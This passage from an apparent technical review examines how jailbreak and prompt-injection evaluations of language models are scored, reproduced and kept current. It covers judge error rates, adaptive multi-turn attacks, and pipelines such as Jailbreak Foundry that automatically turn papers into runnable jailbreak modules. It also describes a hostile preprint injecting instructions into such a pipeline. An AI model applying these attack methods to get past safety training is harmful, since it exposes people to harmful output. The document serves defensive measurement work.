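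A single margin of error for a judge can mislead for the same reason. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a method for long jailbreak conversations, checked its judge on 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The judge had a false-positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of the real successes. From these rates, the paper derives an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. By the formula, the error is that small only if the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%, where false positives and missed successes nearly cancel. At a true ASR of 5%, this judge would report almost 16%.

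### The scanner comparison of 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, measured how often the scanners' own judges were wrong. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, with about 5,000 prompts in all, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand.

In several tests, the possible scoring error was about as large as the measured attack success rate (ASR). The model Command R had an ASR of 23% on Garak's tests for biased or offensive content, with what Brokman and colleagues call a margin of error of 26.4%. They say this worst case corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. On CyberSecEval's tests for dangerous code, ASRs ranged from 10% to 19.5%, with margins of 18% to 20%.

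Their examples show how the mistakes happened. One keyword rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted a reply as a refusal when the model had said it was willing to be unethical. Another rule looked for a certain name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon. A language-model judge identified harmful advice in one half of a reply but marked the attack as failed because the other half contained a refusal. In Giskard, one model writes the requirements that the target must meet. It included a requirement to give users a way to report problems, and the judge then failed a good refusal for not providing one.

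Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's judges the most reliable, but some of the figures behind that rating can't be right as printed. They report error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks on two models, but there were only 20 prompts, so a single mistake would be an error rate of 5%. The printed figures are probably fractions that should read 10% and 20%, which would make PyRIT's average error rate on those attacks about 17%, much the same as garak's.

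The paper also rates garak's attacks as the most effective because they had the highest success rates. But each scanner used its own judge to score the attacks, and a lenient judge would make the same attacks look stronger. A fair comparison would use one judge for all the replies and check that judge's errors separately for each kind of attack.

These results come from software that has since changed a great deal. Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2, while the 2026 releases include garak 0.15.0 and PyRIT 1.1.0. Teams shouldn't use the old error rates to correct results from the new versions. They also can't assume that the judges have improved, so they have to check the ones they use.

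### Repeated tries

The number of tries can change a result as much as the judge does. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. One report could therefore truthfully give a success rate of 1% for this application, and another could give 63%.

False positives also build up over repeated tries. If a judge has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success more than 99% of the time when a completely secure target is attacked 100 times. Many adaptive attacks stop at the first reported success. If each try has a 1% chance of truly succeeding, only about 15% of those first successes would be real with the judge from the example above. Someone should confirm each reported success before the tool stops trying.

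Tries are often not independent. If one objective in 100 succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, 100 tries at one randomly chosen objective have a 1% chance of at least one success, not the 63% that independent tries would give. Tries also affect one another if they share a conversation, the application remembers earlier messages, or a rate limit begins to block requests.

An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one that holds a planned conversation in five stages and up to 15 turns. After each reply, it picks its next technique based on the target's response and which techniques have worked before. It drops techniques that fail badly and removes the failed exchange from the conversation that the target sees. In a single run of each variant, attacks succeeded in 12 of 42 conversations when they had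 to stop after the second stage, and in 41 of 42 when they could continue to the fourth. Raising a one-turn success rate to the power of 15 wouldn't have predicted this, because the turns aren't independent.

A report has to define a try, which could be one message, one conversation or one objective. It should give results separately for each objective and list the number of tries allowed, whether testing stopped at the first success, whether the target started each try in a fresh state, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier tries. For the judge, it should give the model and version, the instructions, the threshold for success, and both error rates on a human-labelled sample from the same tests.

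### One attack, two success rates

Even an error-free judge needs a definition of success. Shen and colleagues use two definitions so that readers can tell partial answers from complete ones. They tested six models released in 2025 on one harmful objective from each of seven categories, which made 42 conversations per run.

In a jury of three language models, one goes through a checklist, another argues against its verdict and the third defends it. After two rounds, the jury votes on each checklist item. Three items are critical: whether the harmful answer is complete and structured, whether it contains real values rather than placeholders, and whether it is specific enough to follow. The looser standard requires at least one of these, and the stricter one requires all three.

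| Run | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Between 19% and 33% of the attacks met only the looser standard. Reporting only the first column would suggest that nearly every conversation produced usable instructions. The settings were the same in all three runs, so the 12-point spread in the stricter rate is due to chance. Neither standard shows that the instructions would work, because the jury only reads them.

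Shen and colleagues checked the jury on 34 human-labelled replies. It caught 19 of the 20 harmful replies but also flagged 5 of the 14 others, a false-positive rate of about 36%. With so few replies, the real rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. Putting these error rates and the results under the looser standard into the correction formula gives a true ASR above 100%, so the error rates from this small sample can't be accurate for the main test. Shen and colleagues describe the check only as a sanity check, and they don't give separate error rates for the two standards.

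The attacker also receives the jury's scores during the conversation, so it can learn what the jury rewards, including replies the jury wrongly accepts. The same jury then decides whether the attack succeeded. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their ASR as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. A separate judge for the final verdict would reduce the problem. One of the models under test, Gemma 3, is also a jury member, which makes its results harder to trust.

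### What 94.5% agreement validates

Jannawar's thesis reports that its GPT-4o judge agreed with human reviewers on 94.5% of replies, or 86 of 91. The sample was drawn by the judge's own labels:

| Judge's label | Replies checked | Reviewers agreed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 43 | 2 were failures |
| Possible success | 6 | 4 | 2 were successes |
| Failure | 40 | 39 | 1 was a possible success |

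The reviewers confirmed 43 of the 45 reported successes they checked, which is good evidence that the judge's reported successes were mostly real. The evidence on missed successes is weaker. The reviewers found no clear success among the 40 replies they checked that the judge had labelled failures, but the judge could still have missed a success in about 7% of such replies. It labelled 290 replies as failures across the three targets, so it could have missed around 20 successes.

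The thesis also claims that the judge never confused a success with a failure, but its own table shows that reviewers downgraded two successes to failures. The methods chapter attributes the check to two outside security professionals who didn't see the judge's labels, while the results chapter attributes it to the researcher. One passage says that reviewers reclassified all six possible successes as successes, but the table shows only two such changes.

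Agreement also depends on the definition of success that the judge and the reviewers shared, which had four categories: revealing hidden instructions, revealing credentials, changing role, and carrying out unauthorised commands or producing out-of-scope output. None of these clearly covers a false statement of fact, although 30 of the library's prompts test for misinformation. Reviewers could agree with the judge on all 30 without anybody checking whether the answers were true.

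The 94.5% doesn't apply to the evolved attacks, because Jannawar scored those with the evolutionary search's own formula. Calling GPT-4o for every candidate would have been too slow and expensive. The thesis reports no human check of that formula, so someone still needs to check the three "breakthroughs" by reading the replies.

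## Turning newly published attacks into library entries

An attack library goes out of date as researchers publish new attacks. To add one, an engineer must work out from the paper what the attack does, write code that fits the library's interface, and check that the implementation succeeds about as often as the paper reported. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jailbreak Foundry* that developers of existing frameworks do all this by hand. New attacks therefore reach the libraries weeks or months after publication, and the quality of each entry depends on how well one engineer understood the paper.

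Running each paper's original code would be simpler, but every repository has its own software requirements, prompts, judge and log format. The published attack success rates aren't comparable either. Fang and colleagues' conference slides give the example of QueryAttack, with a published rate of 82.2%, and Past-Tense, with 88.0%. The first rate is for GPT-4 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and the second is for GPT-4o on JailbreakBench, so they don't show which attack is stronger.

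Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses language models to automate this work. It turns a paper into a module, code that runs the paper's attack through the same interface as every other attack in the library.

### From paper to working module

The system first converts the paper to plain text and downloads the authors' code if the paper links to it. A planner, built on Gemini 3 Pro, then reads the whole paper, including the appendices, where authors often put their prompts. It writes a specification that lists the steps of the attack, the exact templates, the parameters with their default values, and where each part fits in the shared interface. If the paper doesn't specify a detail, the planner looks for it in the authors' code.

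A coder built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the module from this specification and must get it to run without errors on at least one prompt. Its instructions forbid making up a substitute value when a call to a model fails. The failed attempt is then left out of the attack success rate, which is better than counting it as an attack that the target resisted.

An auditor, built on GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. It accepts the module only if every required element is there and nothing else changes how the attack behaves. Otherwise it sends back a list of corrections and the coder revises the module. The number of rounds has a fixed limit, and if the system reaches it, it continues with the current module. None of the attacks in the results took more than five rounds.

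The system then runs the module with the original paper's dataset, target and settings, and with the same judge where feasible. If the ASR is more than ten points below the published one, another agent, which can work on a problem for longer, looks for the cause and repairs the module once. The system keeps the repaired version if its ASR is at least as high as before.

Writing and auditing a module took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range from 3 to 96 minutes. The evaluation against the paper's results comes on top of that. The shared interface also makes the code shorter. For the attacks with usable original code, the modules came to 9,549 lines, compared with 22,714 in the original repositories, a reduction of 58%. (The *Jailbreak Foundry* software page calls it a 42% reduction, but 42% is the share that remains.)

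The planner is the weak point of this design. The auditor is told to work from the planner's specification and not to read the paper, so if the planner misunderstands the attack, the auditor will approve code that reproduces the misunderstanding. Fang and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing one agent at a time with a different model, Kimi K2.5. With Kimi as the planner, the ASR of GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was still 94%. A bad plan did much more damage than no plan, presumably because the coder and the auditor both relied on it. This was one attack and one run of each variant, but it suggests that a person with limited time to review a new module should use it to compare the plan with the paper.

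### How close the copies come to the originals

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers. Usable code existed for 22 of the attacks, and the system built the other eight from the text alone. With $g_i$ as the ASR of the copy of attack $i$ and $p_i$ as the published ASR, the headline result is the mean gap:

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}(g_i - p_i) = +0.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

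The mean gap makes the reproduction look nearly perfect because positive and negative gaps cancel out. The individual gaps range from −16 to +20 points. Twelve of the 30 copies are more than five points away from the published ASR, and six of those are more than ten points away. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs and which Fang and colleagues report as 5.7 points, is a better guide to how far off a single module is likely to be.

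That figure should be 5.9, because three differences in the July 2026 version of the paper don't match the success rates next to them:

| Attack | Published ASR | Copy's ASR | Gap as printed | Correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

The stated mean of +0.26 matches the correct gaps, but the stated mean absolute gap of 5.7 matches the printed ones. These small slips don't change the overall findings. Fang and colleagues also count 16 copies as doing better than the original and 14 as doing worse, but two of the 16 are exact ties.

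The repair step also raises the mean, because it applies only to modules that succeed too rarely, so a module that is 20 points too strong is never repaired. Six attacks went through this step, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without those repairs, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, which is still a small average error but larger than with the repairs.

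Chance alone could explain some of the individual gaps. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, its measured ASR on 50 prompts has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. The papers on three of the attacks also used human judges, while Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, so the gaps for those attacks combine errors in the code with differences in scoring.

To see how much the original code helps, Fang and colleagues built five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once with the authors' code as well. The average ASR was 66.5% from text and 86.3% with code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Each figure in the text-only column below is the attack's ASR with code minus the gain they report for it.

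| Attack | Published | From text alone | With the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

(These rows average 66.3% and 87.1%, so the stated averages are slightly off.)

Access to the code made the attacks stronger, and Fang and colleagues conclude that it also improves fidelity. But for four of the five attacks, the copy made from text alone came closer to the published ASR. The exception is GTA, where the copy made with the code came much closer because the text leaves out much of what the attack needs. The five attacks also aren't typical of the 30, since Fang and colleagues chose them partly because their copies had exceeded the published rates by the widest margins.

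A copy can be stronger than the original because the system has improved the attack. Fang and colleagues partly attribute the 20-point gain for SATA-MLM to better retries, which left fewer invalid or refused attempts. Security teams may welcome the stronger version, but they shouldn't report its results as those of the published attack. A copy that is too weak is more dangerous to a tester, because it makes the target look safer than it is.

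The ASR alone therefore can't establish that a copy is faithful. ReNeLLM, another of the 30 attacks, has a published ASR of 58.9%, and the full system's copy reached 72.4%. When Fang and colleagues removed the planner, the ASR fell to 58.0%. They count this as a loss of 14.4 points, although 58.0% is almost exactly the published figure. They also compared the full system's copy with the original code by hand, found the prompts nearly identical and the search logic intact, and gave it 13 points out of 16. The full system's copy is probably the more faithful one, even though its ASR is further from the published figure.

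Three other attacks went through the same examination, and all four passed, with between 12 and 16 points. In a further check on Past-Tense, the original and the copy succeeded on the same two of three prompts and failed on the third. These checks are better evidence of fidelity than the mean gap, but they cover only a few attacks. A team that wants to rely on a new module could run it and the original code on the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt, because two programs with the same number of successes may have succeeded on different prompts.

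### The same 30 attacks on ten models

With all 30 attacks behind one interface, Fang and colleagues could run them on ten models with the same AdvBench prompts and the same GPT-4o judge. On GPT-5.1, the average attack success rate was 29.5%, but the most successful attack reached 94% and six never succeeded, so a team that tested the model with only those six would have missed its vulnerability to the others.

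The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, at about 9%. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it, and only five succeeded at least 20% of the time. But Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS-Attack 51%. A team that picked five of the attacks at random would have a 69% chance of missing both, and a team that picked ten would have a 44% chance. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, every attack succeeded at least half the time, so any of them would have exposed the weakness. A small library is therefore good at identifying broadly vulnerable models, but much less reliable for models with a few severe weaknesses, as well-defended models are likely to have.

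All ten models are now old, so their individual rates are not a reliable way to judge current products. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were already dated when Fang and colleagues ran the tests, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with several newer models. The differences between attacks are more likely to persist, because a developer can train a model against one kind of attack without protecting it from another.

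Fang and colleagues recommend a small but diverse set of attacks, though diversity is hard to define. They classify attacks by how they search for a working prompt and by how they disguise the request. Mousetrap and JAIL-CON-CIT belong to the same class on both counts, yet on GPT-OSS-120B Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and JAIL-CON-CIT never did. A library with one attack from each class could easily have included JAIL-CON-CIT and left out Mousetrap.

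Conclusions about whole classes can also depend on very few attacks. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants had an average ASR of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from the target's replies. The first class has only five members, and two of them, with rates of 94% and 90%, are versions of the same attack. The other three average 23.5%, slightly below the attacks that learn from replies. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.1 had a specific weakness to one published attack than to take the averages as a sign, as Fang and colleagues do, that the better approach depends on the model.

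### Libraries that grow on their own

Jailbreak Foundry can also look for papers itself. Its software page describes a pipeline that searches the preprint server arXiv, by default over the previous 14 days, and selects practical text-only attacks that don't need access to a model's internals. The pipeline builds and tests these attacks without further instructions, then writes a report that also lists the ones that didn't work.

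*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already described a system of this kind. An agent searches the past year's research and scores each paper on how novel its attack is, how much the attack differs from those already in the library, and the results reported for it. The agent writes code for the promising attacks and combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. It then tries each attack on part of the HarmBench test set, revises the code if fewer than 30% of attempts succeed, and adds the attacks that pass to the library.

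The system started with four human-written attacks and added eight. On Llama 3.1 70B, the original four alone had an ASR of 75%, the added eight alone 78%, and the whole library 82%. The added attacks help, but the seven-point gain over the original four is modest. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system reached 28%. Zhou and colleagues call it the only method with a nontrivial ASR on that model, but they also report 14% for a fixed prompt written by a human expert, which was one of the original four attacks.

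The 30% threshold tests whether an attack works, whereas Jailbreak Foundry compares the attack's result with the published one. An attack can fall below the threshold because the agent coded it badly, because the published result was exaggerated, or because the target used for validation resists it. JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 100% of the time on one of Fang and colleagues' models and never on another, so it would pass or fail depending on which model the system used for validation. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may find narrow weaknesses of one model, and that people who generalise from the results could get a false sense of security.

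A successor from August 2026 learns from its own failures as well as from the literature. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, store each attack as a "skill", a text file that describes when to use the attack and how to carry it out, sometimes with a script attached. The library starts with 16 skills drawn from papers, code repositories and websites. For each harmful request, the system tries the skills one after another until one works. It starts with any skill that it hasn't yet used on that kind of request, then picks the one with the highest value of

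$$\bar{z} + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the skill's average score from the judge on that kind of request, $n$ is the number of times the system has used it there, and $N$ is the total for all skills. The second term favours skills with few tries, so that a bit of early bad luck doesn't rule one out.

After this first stage, the system groups the requests that no skill could solve, looks for patterns in the failures, and writes new skills by revising or combining old ones or inventing something different. According to Wen and colleagues, this second stage raised the ASR by an average of 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 points on HarmBench. The largest gain they highlight is 48.6 points, for GPT-5.4 on AdvBench. The eight targets also include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so these results are far more current than those of the other two systems.

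The gains probably overstate what the new skills contribute. A request counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the ASR can't fall in the second stage, and some of the increase may come from the extra attempts, as with Jannawar's evolved prompts. The system also keeps any new skill that solves at least one previously unsolved request, so a single false positive from the judge is enough for a skill to be kept. However, Wen and colleagues report that several of the new skills also worked unchanged on other requests and other models, which is much better evidence that those skills are effective.

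Some systems that learn from experience don't add new attacks. The agent in *RedEvoAgent* (2026) has a fixed set of seven attack tools, and over time it improves its written guidance for using them. Such a system may make better use of a library, but someone still has to add newly published attacks.

| System | Source of new entries | Condition for keeping an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | Papers, with their code if available | None in terms of ASR; a large shortfall leads to one repair |
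| AutoRedTeamer | Recent papers and new combinations of their ideas | At least 30% success on part of HarmBench |
| JailbreakSkill | Papers, repositories and websites at first, then its own failures | Success on at least one unsolved request |
| RedEvoAgent | None; the seven tools stay the same | Not applicable |

A security team would probably do best to apply two of these conditions in sequence. The comparison with the published result shows whether the module correctly implements the attack, and a trial on several current models shows whether the attack is still worth running. The team can archive an attack that passes the first check but fails the second, in case it works again on a later model.

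### What automation leaves out

The 26 papers are a small selection, since Fang and colleagues' slides cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone. They included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, because they needed a published figure to compare with. This suits an experiment on fidelity, but it favours attacks whose authors used standard tests and reported them clearly. The system may do worse on papers that describe their methods less carefully.

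All 30 attacks are also text-only jailbreaks. None of them plants an instruction in a document for an agent to read, poisons training data or exploits a tool with too many permissions. A team that ran the pipeline for a year would add many entries to its library under AML.T0054 (jailbreak) and LLM01:2026 (prompt injection), which are already crowded, but would barely increase its coverage of either catalogue.

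Attacks on text-to-image models need a different kind of pipeline, because the pipeline has to generate an image, pass it through safety filters and have another model judge the result. Sheng, Sun and colleagues propose one called PixJail. Attacks that need access to a model's internals would require further changes to Jailbreak Foundry's interface.

The system can't extend the shared code itself. Its planner and coder work within the existing interface, so when an attack doesn't fit, an engineer has to extend the code and check it. This will happen most often with attacks unlike any in the library, which are the ones a team would most like to have quickly. *AJAR* (2026) raises a related problem with PyRIT and similar frameworks, where developers hard-code most of an attack's sequence of steps. This makes it awkward to add an attack that branches, backtracks and rewrites parts of the conversation.

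A paper could also attack the system that reads it. The planner is a language model that takes in documents from strangers, so it is exposed to indirect prompt injection through instructions hidden in a paper or in the code it links to. The system doesn't run the original code, but it runs code that its own agents write after reading it, on a machine that holds the access keys for several commercial models. If the pipeline searches for papers automatically, an attacker only has to post a plausible preprint.

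Sabotage would be harder to notice than theft of keys, the more obvious danger. A hidden instruction in the paper could make the planner omit a step that the attack depends on. The auditor would approve the module because the code would match the plan. The repair step would run only if the ASR fell more than ten points short, and the repairing agent would be reading the same paper. The library would then contain a test that is named after the attack but rarely succeeds.

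Fang and colleagues acknowledge that papers and repositories may be hostile, but leave the defences to future work. They suggest treating both as untrusted, inspecting the code in an isolated environment, and checking the agents' intermediate results more strictly. Until these defences exist, a person should choose the papers, and the system should run on a computer with no valuable credentials, using access keys with a low spending limit.

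### Making attacks easier to run

Jailbreak Foundry lets a security team run 30 jailbreaks with a few commands, but its code is public under a licence that allows almost any use, so anyone else can run them too. Previously, an attacker had to find the papers, understand them and get 19 separate code repositories to work, and eight of the attacks had no usable public code. Jailbreak Foundry removes most of that effort, and its pipeline can do the same for new papers.

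Fang and colleagues accept in their paper that the system could make misuse easier, and they call for responsible deployment and release. In their slides, they defend it as measurement infrastructure for researchers and authorised testers, and say that "we do not publish operational attack recipes". That last claim is hard to accept, because the planner copies the attack templates word for word and the modules run. Describing the intended users doesn't keep anyone else out, and the software page leaves it to users to follow the law.

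There are better arguments for releasing the library. The attacks were already public, most of them with code, so a determined attacker gains convenience more than knowledge. The system needs about half an hour to rebuild each attack, so anyone with a good coding agent could also rebuild many of them in an afternoon. Defenders gain more than attackers from having all the attacks in one place, because they need to test against every one, while an attacker needs only one that works. Other researchers also needed the shared code to check whether the copies are faithful.

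These arguments are strongest for old attacks with public code, weaker for the eight attacks that had no usable code before, and weakest for new attacks that a system like JailbreakSkill invents, which no developer has had a chance to defend against. Wen and colleagues have also made their code public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the shared interface, evaluation code and results at once, but hold back modules for new or newly working attacks until the affected developers have had time to respond. Authorised testers could get them earlier on request. This would make the release somewhat less open and delay those modules by a few weeks, about as long as manual integration takes now.

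## How quickly fixed tests lose their value

Suppose a security team runs the same 300 jailbreak prompts against every release of its chatbot. Two years ago 30% of them succeeded, and now 5% do. The chatbot may have become much safer, or the prompts may have become too well known to reveal much. The team needs to find out which before it reports an improvement or discards the prompts.

### Why a success rate falls

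The target may now resist the whole class of attack, including unpublished examples. Or its developer may have trained it on the public prompts or added a filter that recognises them, in which case the same attack may still work when reworded.

The application around the model may also have changed. If the developer removes an assistant's permission to delete email, a planted instruction to delete email will fail even if the model follows it.

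Finally, attackers may have moved to other methods. In records of live attacks, an old method's success rate can fall because competent attackers have stopped using it. Replaying the same prompts on the same version of the target would still give the same result, but the test no longer represents the attacks the application faces.

| Cause | What to compare | What the tester would see |
|---|---|---|
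| More robust target | Public prompts and unseen prompts of the same class, on the old and new releases | Both rates fall by similar amounts |
| Training on public prompts, or a filter for them | The same | The rate for public prompts falls much further |
| Changed application | The old and new models, each inside the old and new applications | The rate falls in the new application with either model |
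| Attackers using other methods | A replay on a saved copy of the old target, and recent attack records | The replay gives the old rate, but the records contain other methods |

The comparison with unseen prompts works only if both sets belong to the same class. A team can ensure this by writing 400 prompts at once, splitting them at random and keeping one half secret. Any later gap between the halves' success rates must then come from the exposure of the public half or from chance. With 200 prompts in each half and a success rate of about 30%, chance could produce a gap of up to nine percentage points.

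Published comparisons are less careful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which screen prompts for harmful requests, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. It may have learned the public prompts, but the new ones may also have been harder, because they used context to disguise the harmful request while the public ones were openly harmful.

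*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a widely used detector, protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set the detector hadn't seen. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation. However, JailbreakBench published JBB-Behaviors as a list of plain requests, half of them harmless, so the detector may have scored zero because it was built to spot disguised attacks.

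The same problem affects a much larger study of chat models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote known harmful tasks in literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 frontier models. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 65.0%, depending on the style. The original prompts are clearly a poor test of how these models handle unusual wording. But the rewriting is itself an attack, so the gap doesn't prove that developers trained on the originals. Testing new requests in the original plain style would help settle this. If those also succeeded about 4% of the time, training on the exact prompts would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

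Models can also be sensitive to wording for no particular reason. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of ordinary questions, found that models often fail a question but answer a paraphrase correctly, as well as the reverse. A tester should therefore count changes in both directions. If 30 of 200 attacks start working after rewording and 28 stop working, wording matters, but there is no sign that the developer targeted the originals.

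A single prompt can stop working by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tried 3,212 prompts on a range of models. Only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built on the same base model, so changing the base model could disable many old tests at once without making the application safer. It's better to draw conclusions from a large group of prompts than from one famous jailbreak that no longer works.

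### Attacks and detectors over time

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly a fixed jailbreak detector becomes less effective as attacks change. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 distinct jailbreaks and their vote histories from 188 archived copies of the site. They drew ten for each day, sometimes favouring the most popular, as a novice might, and sometimes those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced attacker might. They combined each jailbreak with a harmful request. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

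Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and then froze it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also compared it with detectors that they retrained every week, with each set to raise a false alarm on only one harmless prompt in a thousand:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, whole period | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
|---|---|---|
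| Frozen after the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Over the whole period, the frozen detector missed 14 times as many jailbreaks as the one retrained on its own verdicts. Retraining on human labels caught 99.7%, the same as retraining on the detector's own verdicts, so the labels brought no visible benefit. But the advantage over the frozen detector depended on the first batch of human-labelled data. When that batch covered only a week, and the detectors were allowed ten times as many false alarms, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% and the frozen one 98.0%.

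The detector was frozen, so the extra misses must come from changes in the jailbreaks. The old examples became less representative within months, though gradually. The data probably makes keeping up look easier than it is, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeats of 76 texts with different requests attached. Once one of these texts has appeared, a retrained detector is likely to encounter it again.

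The retrained detector did poorly on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated methods that weren't in the data, AutoDAN and Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Of the prompts that had produced harmful replies, it caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A library that adds only variations of its existing tests would have the same weakness, however often somebody updates it.

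Targets can change much faster than this. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another's defences with prompt injections. When players changed their defence within a week of a successful attack, the median delay was 2.9 hours. Later attacks from the same family succeeded 22% of the time against the changed defences, down from 52% before the change. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before and 26% after. The attacks hadn't become weaker in general, so the changed defences probably explain most of the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 52% and 22% come from partly different incidents.

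Nobody seems to have repeated the *JailbreaksOverTime* measurement with 2026 attacks, but several newer studies compare successive models. *JailMeter* reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models, especially within a family. It attributes this to better safety training, but the attacks were public, so developers may also have trained against these particular methods. The trend isn't uniform, because larger models are better at following a complicated attack once it gets past their safety training.

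A later model can also lose earlier gains in robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model, with no human expert, to search for failures in three Anthropic models. A panel of judges confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5, and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although the Fable 5.1 tests used only half as many families of attack. On matched attacks, Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. A team that had deleted its older tests after good results on Fable 5 could have missed the decline.

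Studies of this kind need at least three versions of a model, because comparing only the oldest and newest can miss changes in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined a related problem, the gap between how often models write code that works and how often that code is secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the oldest, but it had widened in between.

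### Jailbreak Distillation

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build a fixed test set that a team can easily rebuild when it becomes less effective. The method starts with 200 harmful objectives from HarmBench and four small open models, called development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Four existing attack programs, including TAP, turn the objectives into a large pool of candidate prompts. The software counts how many of the four models each prompt defeats and keeps the 500 prompts with the highest counts. A separate version uses four other attack programs to build multi-turn conversations.

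To update the set, a team adds new development models or attacks, or reruns the programs with different random choices, and then selects prompts again. Every target gets the same 500 prompts, and the compute-intensive search runs only once.

On ten models that weren't used to build the set, the prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average. A random 500 from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and HarmBench's original requests succeeded 18.4% of the time, so the selection step accounts for much of the improvement. The prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time on one of the ten, a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful output inside the model. The other nine therefore averaged about 90%. Zhang and colleagues report that the prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model in a further test of 13, but those 13 didn't include the model with circuit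 breakers.

A very effective test set can be worse at telling models apart, because nearly every prompt succeeds on nearly every model. Zhang and colleagues count the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The most effective set separated 32 of the 45 pairs among ten models, while the random set separated 39. The most effective set also left out 45 of the 200 objectives. Selecting the best prompts for each objective in turn kept all 200 objectives and separated 38 pairs, with a success rate of 73.3%. That method looks like the better choice for comparing releases.

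The prompts might also work unusually well on relatives of the development models. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without the Llama models, and then without the Gemma model:

| Family left out | Model tested | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
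| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

All four rates fell, which is consistent with some bias towards relatives, but none fell by more than 1.6 points. A more serious bias could come from the four development models all being small and open, with no unusual defences, so the selection favours prompts that defeat models of this kind. Leaving out one family can't reveal this bias, but the 7.0% on the model with circuit breakers suggests that it exists. CAISI found the same pattern in its contest, where attacks on weak models often failed on robust ones.

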